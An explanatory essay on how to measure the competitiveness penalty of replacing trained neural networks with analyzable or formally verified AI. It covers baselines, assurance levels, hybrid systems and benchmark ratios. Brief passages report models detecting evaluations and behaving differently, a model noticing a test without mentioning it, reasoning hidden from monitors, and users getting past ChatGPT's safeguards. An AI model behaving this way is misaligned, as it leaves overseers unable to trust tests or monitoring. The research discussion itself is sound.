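# Measuring the competitiveness penalty of switching from trained neural networks to analyzable AI

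## The proposal to switch and the objection that it costs too much

Nearly every leading AI system in 2026 is a trained neural network. Such a network's behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from data, and nobody has a readable account of why it acts as it does. Some researchers want developers to switch to analyzable AI, meaning systems designed so that people or proof tools can inspect, predict or verify their behaviour. The aim is assurance, or justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system will stay within stated limits. Critics usually reply that such systems are too weak, too expensive or too late to compete. The switching penalty is what a developer or user loses by switching, whether in performance, money, time or range of tasks. Some claim that this penalty is prohibitive, and others that switching would bring a net gain.

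### How a trained network comes to be opaque

A neural network converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they start out random. The training software runs the network on existing text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over trillions of tokens. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

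No one writes down rules for a neural network. Training gives each weight a value that, together with all the others, lowered the error or raised the score. The weights are the complete mechanism, but someone who reads them still cannot tell what the system will do in a new situation.

In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that developers are in effect training circuits, although people stopped wiring up circuits for each calculation as soon as general-purpose computers and programming languages arrived. He explained that programs are very powerful but brittle. A slight change usually breaks a program, so training can't follow a smooth path of small improvements as it can with a network. If Russell is right, we should expect some penalty for leaving networks, at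 least until somebody invents a programming language that tolerates small changes. He thinks the older technology may still turn out to be the right direction.

### What would replace it

The alternatives fall into four main families, which differ considerably in how much of their workings people can inspect. Networks built to be interpretable still learn from data, but the designer constrains them, for instance by forcing each decision through a layer of named concepts or by keeping most connections at zero so that people can trace the rest. Logic-based and planning systems store facts and rules as explicit statements and reach conclusions by steps that anyone can retrace.

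A probabilistic program describes in code how the data could have arisen, including the role of chance, and a general algorithm infers the likely causes of the observations. One such program uses a written model of geophysics to infer what caused the waveforms recorded at about 150 seismic stations that monitor for nuclear tests.

The last family formally verifies the product rather than the system that produced it. This requires a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what counts as a correct or acceptable result, precise enough for a machine to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British government research programme, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. A certificate is the evidence that a system meets its specification. A trained network can do the difficult task of finding the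 proof, because a small trusted program checks it. However, verifying a piece of software gives no insight into the network that wrote it.

### The case for switching

Starting from what society already demands of dangerous machinery, Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, told a meeting of safety researchers that AI must become "much more like aviation, and nuclear power". He dislikes the phrase "making AI safe" because it takes the system as given, as if an alien spaceship had landed and we had to make its contents harmless. He would build AI from elements that engineers understand, joined in ways they understand, so that they can analyse the whole as they would a power plant. He calls this "well-founded AI" in his *Safe AI* slides (2023), where he says that black boxes are unlikely to support the assurance required.

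Russell has since become blunter. Early in 2026 he told Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that because nobody understands how these systems work, the only thing anyone could prove about them is that they are not safe. He added that they never will be safe as companies now build them. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the numbers behind this view. Society accepts a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, but some chief executives acknowledge a risk nearer one in ten, which is ten million times too high. The executives' figure is a guess, so the factor does little more than show how large a shortfall Russell has in mind.

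Russell's remedy is to bar AI systems from release until they meet safety requirements. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared this with the rule that an aeroplane may not carry passengers until it meets the safety requirements. He concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane and hard to define for AI. In the 2024 talk he avoided this problem by proposing red lines, a short list of plainly unacceptable acts, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. A developer would have to show that the system will not commit them.

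Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Russell and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that more testing is not enough, because a test result holds only while the world resembles the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, unless other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical guarantees that AI meets standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They also hold that systems with such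 guarantees could stay competitive with systems that have none, and measuring the competitiveness penalty would test this claim.

Bengio shares the goal but proposes a much smaller change. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research group, he described current safety work as a game of cat and mouse in which companies patch their models, while the most advanced models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. He does not claim to know that the patches will fail, but he considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe too high. Yet he thinks a full redesign with absolute proofs would need a formula that returns 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that nobody can write one for matters involving people and society.

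Bengio's own design, Scientist AI, remains a large neural network trained by gradient descent. It differs in its training data, which mark "somebody said X" differently from "X is true", and in its objective, which never rewards the network for the consequences of its predictions. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, summarises the group's mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to give such a predictor hidden goals. LawZero adds that the argument is not an absolute guarantee and does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The design makes one property of the system, whether it has hidden goals, open to analysis, but most of the weights remain as unreadable as before.

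### The objection

Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, makes the commercial version of the objection in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford much extra spending on alignment unless a standard binds everyone, and that being even 10% more expensive might lose them too many customers. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways. Leike is discussing safety work on ordinary trained networks, and if that work can make a company's product too expensive to compete, replacing the network looks like an even greater commercial risk.

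Governments make the same argument about rival countries. According to Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*, a Romanian report from September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. In Russell's hostile paraphrase, the companies argue that they cannot make high-confidence statements about safety, so a rule requiring such statements would stop them, and China would take over the world.

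Russell's answer is that the companies chose a technology about which such statements are impossible, and that this is their problem and not the human race's. He imagines an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, found that the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and lobbied the regulator out of the way. He also points out that unsafe air travel would have no passengers. These replies concern who should bear the penalty and whether an unsafe product is worth having, but they do not make the penalty smaller. Russell admitted in the same talk that his side is not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy something else.

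The objection also concerns timing. The programme Ammann now directs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had earmarked £18 million for fine-tuning AI models to work with its verification tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), by the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explains that ARIA cancelled this part because the leading companies' models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive without the programme's help. ARIA moved the money to the tools instead. A publicly funded team could not expect to keep ahead of the frontier in machine learning, but the verification work stood to gain from better networks, so the episode only partly supports the objection.

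### Three kinds of competitiveness, three taxes

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes the complaints that a system is too weak, too expensive or too late. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it sooner than its rivals, or not much later.

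Whether quality, price or delay matters most depends on the contest. Suppose one project's system is twice as capable as its rival's, at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build. If the first system past some threshold improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage, the better project loses. If AI instead spreads through the economy over several decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and price and quality decide the outcome. In a long political struggle between a few factions, each looking for the shrewdest possible adviser, quality matters far more than price. Kokotajlo offers these as illustrations, not forecasts. He also suspects that a well-known argument for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning systems built by roughly present methods, comes down to the worry that nothing else may be ready in time.

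Leike defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning a system and distinguishes three kinds. The performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, in researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has only been trained to predict the next token, into one aligned well enough to release. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess is a development cost of 5–20% of GPT-3's. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. The performance tax can be negative, as when human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

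The two lists match only in part. On performance, Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, while Kokotajlo compares it with the best rival. A company's performance tax therefore doesn't determine whether it leads the market, which also depends on how strong its starting model was. Kokotajlo's cost-competitiveness covers both building and running a system. Leike's development tax covers the building, but much of the running cost falls under his performance tax, because he prefers to express lost performance as extra computation when the system is used.

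Leike's time tax fits this proposal worst, because it measures time only from the point when a pretrained model exists. No planner or probabilistic program yet has the range of a modern chatbot. The objectors worry about the years of research needed to build one, and the time tax leaves those years out.

### Why switching is not just a larger tax

Researchers can measure the effect of adding safety training to an existing model by testing the pretrained model before and after that training and comparing the results. The financial cost can be modest. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post, cites an estimate that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add 1–2% to developers' costs, and compares about $25 million for internal testing with $25 billion for training runs. (Those two amounts alone give 0.1%, so the estimate presumably includes more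 than testing.) Such figures cover the cost of checking and adjusting the kind of systems companies already build, and don't include the cost of building a different kind.

A change of paradigm may leave no common baseline for measuring the penalty. A rule-based planner, for example, has no pretrained version to compare it with. Its developers spend their money on people who write rules and models, while a neural network's developers spend theirs on data and computing, and the two systems may not even attempt the same tasks. The measured penalty therefore depends on what the evaluator chooses to compare.

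Bengio's design is a halfway case. Because it keeps the neural network, LawZero can train small versions from scratch, with fewer than ten billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Bengio expects his versions to be more capable, because their reasoning is better structured, and at most slightly more expensive to train. Using one to monitor an existing model of equal ability would roughly double the computing bill. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that the method would produce better models, since companies would then be investing more in it. Bengio replied that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that the race took up all their attention. He was still raising money for the proof of concept at the time of the interview, so the negative penalty he expected was a prediction.

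The other families may be unable to do some tasks at all. For example, nobody has a formal specification of a good letter of condolence, so a system allowed to release only verified outputs cannot write one with its assurance intact. More money or computation won't change that until somebody finds a specification. Averaging performance over the remaining tasks would hide this loss completely. The penalty will also change over time, because the networks keep improving and so do the tools for checking what they produce. Anyone who puts a number on the switching penalty therefore has to say how much people lose, on which tasks, and for how long.

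## Choosing which systems to compare and how much assurance is being bought

The same analyzable system can appear to have almost no competitiveness penalty or a prohibitive one, depending on what evaluators compare it with and how much assurance they require. They make both choices before measuring anything.

### The baseline

The cleanest comparison is between two systems built with the same data, budget and method, except for the feature that makes one of them analyzable. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) comes close to this. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every component reads from one shared channel and adds its results to it, so it is hard to tell which component did what. Kerce and Fox split the channel in two and limited how far the attention heads, the parts that fetch information from earlier words, can mix their results. In models with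 29 million weights, keeping the heads fully separate raised the validation loss (the prediction error on text held back from training) by 8% compared with ordinary dense models. If the models differ in nothing else, the separation caused the whole increase.

Even a matched pair tends to favour the older design, because engineers have spent years finding good settings for ordinary transformers and the analyzable model is usually trained with those same settings. The models in these pairs are also mostly small, because few people will pay for a second large model just for comparison. Matched pairs are possible only when the analyzable system is itself a modified network. For a planner or a probabilistic program, the nearest substitute is to give two teams the same task, money and deadline, but then the result also depends on the teams' skill.

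What the researchers match also matters. Kerce and Fox held size fixed and measured the lost performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, matched sparse and dense models on prediction error and compared how many parts each needed for simple tasks. Matching on error makes the performance penalty zero by construction and shifts the loss to training computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that training sparse models takes substantially more computation than usual.

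A second possible baseline is an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) of the same size. Comparing against it shows what a user with fixed hardware gives up today, but the gap also reflects differences in data, training budget and recipe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons for one design. It found a small fixed offset against matched models, but a shortfall of roughly 10% in average benchmark score against open models trained on 2 to 16 times more computation. The benchmark scores alone don't show how much of the 10% comes from the smaller training budget.

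The best system on the market is the right baseline for a customer who would otherwise buy it. But comparing against it is a nearly useless test of the design, because the commercial system was also built with unpublished data, a far larger budget and years of engineering.

Suppose an analyzable model scores 60 on some test, its matched twin 62, an open model of the same size 68 and the best commercial system 90. A developer who could have built the twin loses 2 points by choosing the analyzable model, and a customer who could have bought the commercial system loses 30. But 28 of those 30 points come from the extra data, money and labour behind the commercial system, so they aren't part of the penalty for analyzability. The 2-point penalty applies at the frontier only if it stays the same when the budget grows a thousandfold.

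### What the penalty buys

A network that works through named concepts lets an engineer see which concepts pushed an output in which direction and reduce the influence of any one of them. However, a fixed list of concepts cannot capture everything in the input, as Madsen and colleagues explain, so designers of text-generating models add an unnamed channel for the rest, and the named concepts don't describe what passes through it. Tracing a complete small circuit gives a different kind of assurance. Gao and colleagues traced all 12 components that determine whether a sparse model closes a piece of code with a single or a double quotation mark. This is close to a full understanding of that behaviour, but it is not a behaviour that people worry about. A proof about a system's outputs covers every case in the formal specification, even if the system itself is unreadable.

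Proofs and tests also differ in strength. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks five methods by rigour and cost. Simulation, the cheapest, gives statistical coverage. Next come probabilistic bounds, then a monitor that enforces rules while the system runs, then a mathematical proof within set bounds, and finally a proof without those bounds.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three components that their guarantees rest on: the world model, which predicts the effects of the system's actions, from 0 to 5; the specification, from 0 to 7; and the verifier, from 0 to 10. A verifier at level 2 runs a standard set of tests, and one at level 9 establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure. They want a verifier of at least level 8. A specification at level 3 covers a few easily formalised properties, while one at level 7 would encode everything humans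 might want.

A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low one on another. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so a developer who reports it without ε leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

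None of these scales has a grade for readable concepts or circuits. Anyone measuring the penalty of a readable model therefore has to say what reading the model lets people do, such as predict a failure before it happens, and then show that people can do it.

### The trade-off curve

For any kind of assurance, one can plot the best performance attainable at each level. Kerce and Fox's design has an adjustable setting, so they can report several points on this curve. When heads mix freely, the design is an ordinary transformer. Letting heads exchange only simple scaling factors raises validation loss by 2.5%, and separating them fully raises it by 8%. Kerce and Fox recommend the milder restriction. A supporter could correctly quote 2.5% and a critic 8%, and they would be disagreeing about how much separation is needed.

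The trade-off between performance and readability also changes with model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that larger weight-sparse models have smaller circuits at equal performance and perform better at equal readability. A measurement from one small model may therefore overstate the penalty at a larger size. It may also understate the penalty, because researchers still struggle to keep these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

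Some parts of the curve may always be steep. Even Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and concede that there may be a fundamental trade-off. They propose that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the proof hold for all of them. This keeps the model interpretable but presumably restricts the system more, since it must also avoid actions that would be harmless given what people actually do.

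Trained networks may be unable to reach the highest levels of assurance. If a regulator required such a level, even a weak analyzable system would be the best one available, and the penalty at that level would be negative.

### What a finished network already offers

A developer who switches gains the difference in assurance between the two systems, and a trained network already provides some. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known teams working on explaining networks after training. For years the team mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the focus had moved to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has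 proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

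*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a translation method that trains one copy of a model to put the model's internal activity into words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions brought up cases where the model had internally registered that it was in a test but had not mentioned it. This is useful to an auditor, but a description that shows no problem can't rule one out, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

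Others are more hopeful about reading the network directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The two figures may come from different tests, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could combine with another to serve a harmful plan. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons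 selected by an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

The assurance available from trained networks can also fall. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. A comparison should therefore state when the baseline's assurance was assessed, as well as when its benchmark score was measured.

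Ideally, evaluators would apply the same test of assurance to both of the systems being compared. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an attempt in which a language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters, and the researchers check that account against new data. Most nonzero weights failed this test even in the two sparse models, where 17–35% passed, compared with 5–9% in two dense models.

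### When a network with a checker counts as a switch

In a hybrid system, a trained network proposes answers and an analyzable component checks them or carries them out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such systems because the guarantee holds if the verifier and the world model together establish that an output meets the specification, even when the network is uninterpretable. On this view, a developer can keep the network and still count as having switched to analyzable AI.

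The stricter answer is to remove the network, at least from the parts that matter. Russell's wish to build AI from elements that engineers understand suggests this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version of it as complementary, with verifiable software replacing the network in the deployed system or its key modules. A network may help write that software but isn't part of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that distilling a network's skills into verified code also reduces capability, because the system may be able to express only some of those skills as code. For example, a physicist can usually program a method she has discovered for steering rockets, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

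The choice of which systems and tasks to compare can affect the penalty more than any measured result. Suppose a neural network completes 80 of 100 tasks, including 36 of the 40 that have a formal specification. With a checker attached, the network produces certified answers to 35 of those 40. A planner with no network completes 15. On the 40 specified tasks, the penalty is 1 task if the network with a checker counts as analyzable and 21 if it doesn't. On all 100 tasks, the penalty is 45 or 65.

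A workable rule is to assume that the network proposes the worst answer it can. If the stated limit still holds, the hybrid counts as analyzable, but only for that limit and for outputs the checker has passed. Everything else it produces counts as the work of a trained network. Machine-checked mathematics qualifies easily because the checker rejects bad proofs. A system whose checker is another trained network does not qualify. A self-driving car with a verified braking controller is harder to classify. Engineers can specify safe behaviour for the whole car even when they cannot specify correct object recognition. But if the controller relies on a learned detector to notice pedestrians, the worst answer is that the road is clear when someone is in it, and the car qualifies only if the proof allows for such errors.

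The rule also limits the assurance to what the specification covers. A program with provably correct outputs may still leak secrets through its running time if the specification doesn't cover timing. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about hybrids, so an evaluator should report the penalty under both answers.

### Neglect or limit

When analyzable AI does badly in a comparison, its supporters often say the comparison is unfair because the industry has put nearly all its money and talent into trained networks. If so, existing analyzable systems perform well below the best that could be built, and the measured gap mostly reflects past differences in investment.

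There is some evidence that the penalty depends on how a model is designed. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, and reports language models that match equivalent opaque ones while satisfying all his interpretability constraints. This result applies to interpretability as his premises define it and is not a proof about behaviour. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports that earlier designs of this type stayed small because each layer needed a large learned dictionary, which took too much memory. Replacing the dictionary with a fixed rule made training feasible at the scale of GPT-2, with a "modest interpretability tax". Cammarata gives a case where interpretability was a by-product. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image network were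 interpretable, but 99–100% were after architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same size and data.

In other cases, more funding for programmers would not obviously help. A physicist can recognise her mother but can't write down how she does it, and nobody else has explicit access to the method either. Gao and colleagues, who built the sparse models, think these models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. But the inefficiency may partly reflect past investment, which produced AI chips suited to dense arithmetic.

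Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Give both members of a matched pair the same number of tuning runs, then double it. If neglect is the cause, the analyzable one should gain more.
- Repeat the comparison at several budgets. A gap that widens with equal spending on both sides suggests a limit. A constant gap, like Madsen and colleagues' offset, counts against a growing penalty but doesn't show that the offset will ever vanish.
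- Sort the failures by cause. A missing rule that an expert could write in an afternoon is neglect, and a task for which no expert can state a rule may be a limit.

One analyzable system that performs as well as the neural network it is compared with is enough to refute an inherent limit at that level of assurance on those tasks, but only a mathematical proof could establish such a limit, however many attempts fail. This makes it hard to refute the argument that analyzable systems lag because they have been neglected, so its supporters should say in advance what result, after how much spending, would change their minds. Even if they are right, a company that must choose a system this year still faces the full gap.

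### What a measurement must state

1. The baseline, with its date, and what the two sides share in data, training budget, size and tuning effort.
2. The assurance on each side, by the same test where one exists. For a proof, this includes the property proved and the assumptions about the world.
3. The chosen point on the trade-off curve, and any other points measured.
4. Whether hybrids count, and the result if they don't.
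5. How the evaluators picked the tasks, and how they scored a refusal to answer.

Rigged comparisons usually go wrong in the choice of systems or in how they account for assurance. A critic may compare a hand-written rule system from decades ago with this year's best commercial model, or count every refusal as an error even though the system provides its assurance by refusing. A supporter may choose an outdated or badly tuned network as the rival, or call a hybrid system verified even though it passes on unchecked answers whenever its checker fails. Percentages need particular care. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) openly counts the zeros in a sparse model as trivially interpretable. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, someone who can explain 17% of the nonzero weights could therefore advertise the model as 99.9% interpretable.

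## Comparing benchmark scores

Once evaluators have chosen the baseline and the kind of assurance, benchmark scores are the easiest thing to compare. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions in a standard test that a system answers correctly. Dividing the analyzable system's score by the trained network's gives a score ratio. There are at least three ways to calculate this ratio, and the results can differ a great deal.

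### Three ratios from one pair of scores

Suppose an analyzable system scores 90% on a test with four options per question, and a trained network scores 95%. The raw ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95. Random guessing would score 25%, so only the part of each score above 25% reflects skill. The ratio above chance is (90 − 25)/(95 − 25), or about 0.93. The analyzable system gets 10% of the questions wrong and the network gets 5% wrong, so the error ratio is 2. The same scores therefore support a supporter's claim that the analyzable system keeps 95% of the network's performance and a critic's claim that it makes twice as many mistakes.

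A gap of five points looks quite different lower down the scale:

| Scores on a four-option test | Raw ratio | Ratio above chance | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% against 95% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| 60% against 65% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 30% against 35% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.08 |

The right choice depends mostly on what a wrong answer costs. The raw ratio suits work where every right answer is worth the same and a wrong one does little harm, such as tagging holiday photos. The error ratio suits work where somebody has to find and repair the mistakes, or where mistakes injure people. The ratio above chance is for multiple-choice tests, especially when one of the systems is close to guessing. (Correcting for guessing doesn't change the error ratio, because it multiplies both error rates by the same factor.)

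Error ratios become unreliable when scores are close to 100%. If one system scores 90% and another 95%, their error rates appear to be 10% and 5%. But if the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, and both systems answered those questions correctly, their real error rates are 7% and 2%, and the ratio is 3.5 instead of 2. Small tests also add noise. On a test with 200 questions, the same scores mean 20 errors against 10, which is barely enough to rule out luck.

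### No true zero and no equal steps

All these ratios are valid comparisons of scores on one set of questions, but they don't justify saying that the analyzable system is "95% as capable".

Suppose the test has 100 questions, and an editor deletes 80 that both systems answer correctly. The scores become 10 out of 20 and 15 out of 20, and the raw ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.67, although neither system has changed. If the editor instead adds 100 questions that both systems fail, the raw ratio stays at 0.95, but the error ratio drops from 2 to 1.05 (110 errors against 105). Anyone who controls the mix of easy and hard questions can therefore change either ratio substantially.

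As a measure of capability, a benchmark score has neither a true zero nor equal steps. Length in metres has both, so one plank can be twice as long as another. Temperature in Celsius has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so ten degrees of warming is the same amount anywhere on the scale, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A benchmark score of zero doesn't mean that a system has no ability, and the step from 50% to 55% may take far more or far less improvement than the step from 90% to 95%.

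If the network beats the analyzable system on a broad set of questions, it is probably better at that kind of question. But how much better is undefined until someone specifies what the systems will be used for. A drafting tool that is right 90% of the time may be worth nearly as much as one that is right 95% of the time, while a tool that calculates drug doses may be useless at either accuracy.

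### Combined capability indices

Item response theory offers a partial remedy. It comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses it to combine many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic method. They give each AI model *m* a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume that

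score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have models in common, the fit can rank two models that were never tested on the same one.

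With a slope of 1, and ignoring guessing, a score of 90% puts the analyzable system in the invented example 2.20 units above the test's difficulty. The network's 95% puts it 2.94 units above, so the gap is about 0.75. On a harder test where the analyzable system scored 50%, the same gap would put the network at 68%. Unlike the raw ratio, the formula accounts for how score differences shrink near the ceiling.

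The index still gives no meaning to "90% as capable". Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary, and so is the size of the unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The first is 79% of the second, but that ratio would change if the zero were placed elsewhere. Ho and colleagues also found that the index predicts fairly well the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time, and that this length grows exponentially with capability. By their conversion, GPT-4.5 can complete tasks only about 13% as long as GPT-5 can, so the ratio between the two models also depends on whether capability is expressed as an index score or a task length.

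Differences on the index are safer to interpret than ratios, but they depend on the assumed curve, σ. Epoch AI says that the index's absolute values are meaningless alone, but that its scale is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. That holds only if σ, once shifted and stretched, has the right shape for every benchmark. A different S-curve could fit the scores about as well but widen some gaps and narrow others.

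For analyzable AI, the assumption that one number captures capability is a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues say that it is false and that they chose it for simplicity. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, but these are modest departures among systems of broadly the same kind. A theorem prover may be superb at one type of task and unable to attempt the rest, so its place on a single scale would mean very little. A LessWrong post that describes a four-axis Bayesian version of Epoch's index similarly notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, which no single scale of difficulty can represent. With four axes, the penalty becomes four numbers, and someone has to decide how to weight them.

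Sparse data can also bias the result. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, a rule that would exclude many specialised systems. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar index to track AI prices, keeps imprecise estimates but pulls them towards the average of the models that went on sale in the same month. Nearly all of those models are trained networks, so this method would raise the estimated score of a weaker analyzable model with few test results and understate the penalty.

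### Tests that are too easy, too hard or too convenient

A test can separate two systems only if at least one of them gets some questions right and some wrong. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande. A supporter of switching can therefore report a ratio near 1 by picking an old test that every system passes, and a critic can report a ratio of 0 by picking one on which the analyzable system gets nothing right. Neither ratio limits how large the real gap might be. Even the zero is uncertain, since a system that fails all of 50 questions could still have a true success rate of about 6%.

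New benchmarks cause a related problem for the indices. When few models do well on a benchmark, nearly all its scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

What the tests cover matters at least as much. Planning puzzles with fully stated rules suit a planner, while ratings by people who chat with two systems suit a trained network. Madsen and colleagues' shortfall of roughly 10% comes from an average, so it depends on which tests were included. The best protection is to choose tests from the user's actual work before anyone sees the results, and to publish each score as well as the average.

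### Tables of data

Direct comparisons are most common for tabular data, such as a bank's loan applications, with one row per case and one column per fact. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She said that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the columns are meaningful, so people making high-stakes decisions should use a model they can read instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

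Many tests of this claim use the explainable boosting machine (EBM). This is a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each column:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_m(x_m)

Each x is a column, such as age or income, and each f is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. β₀ is a starting value, and g puts the prediction y on a scale where adding makes sense. EBMs usually also include some functions of two columns, which people can view as contour maps. An EBM learns its curves from many small decision trees. The usual alternatives, boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, also add up many trees. They are not neural networks, but they are opaque in practice because each tree can combine several columns and nobody can read the total.

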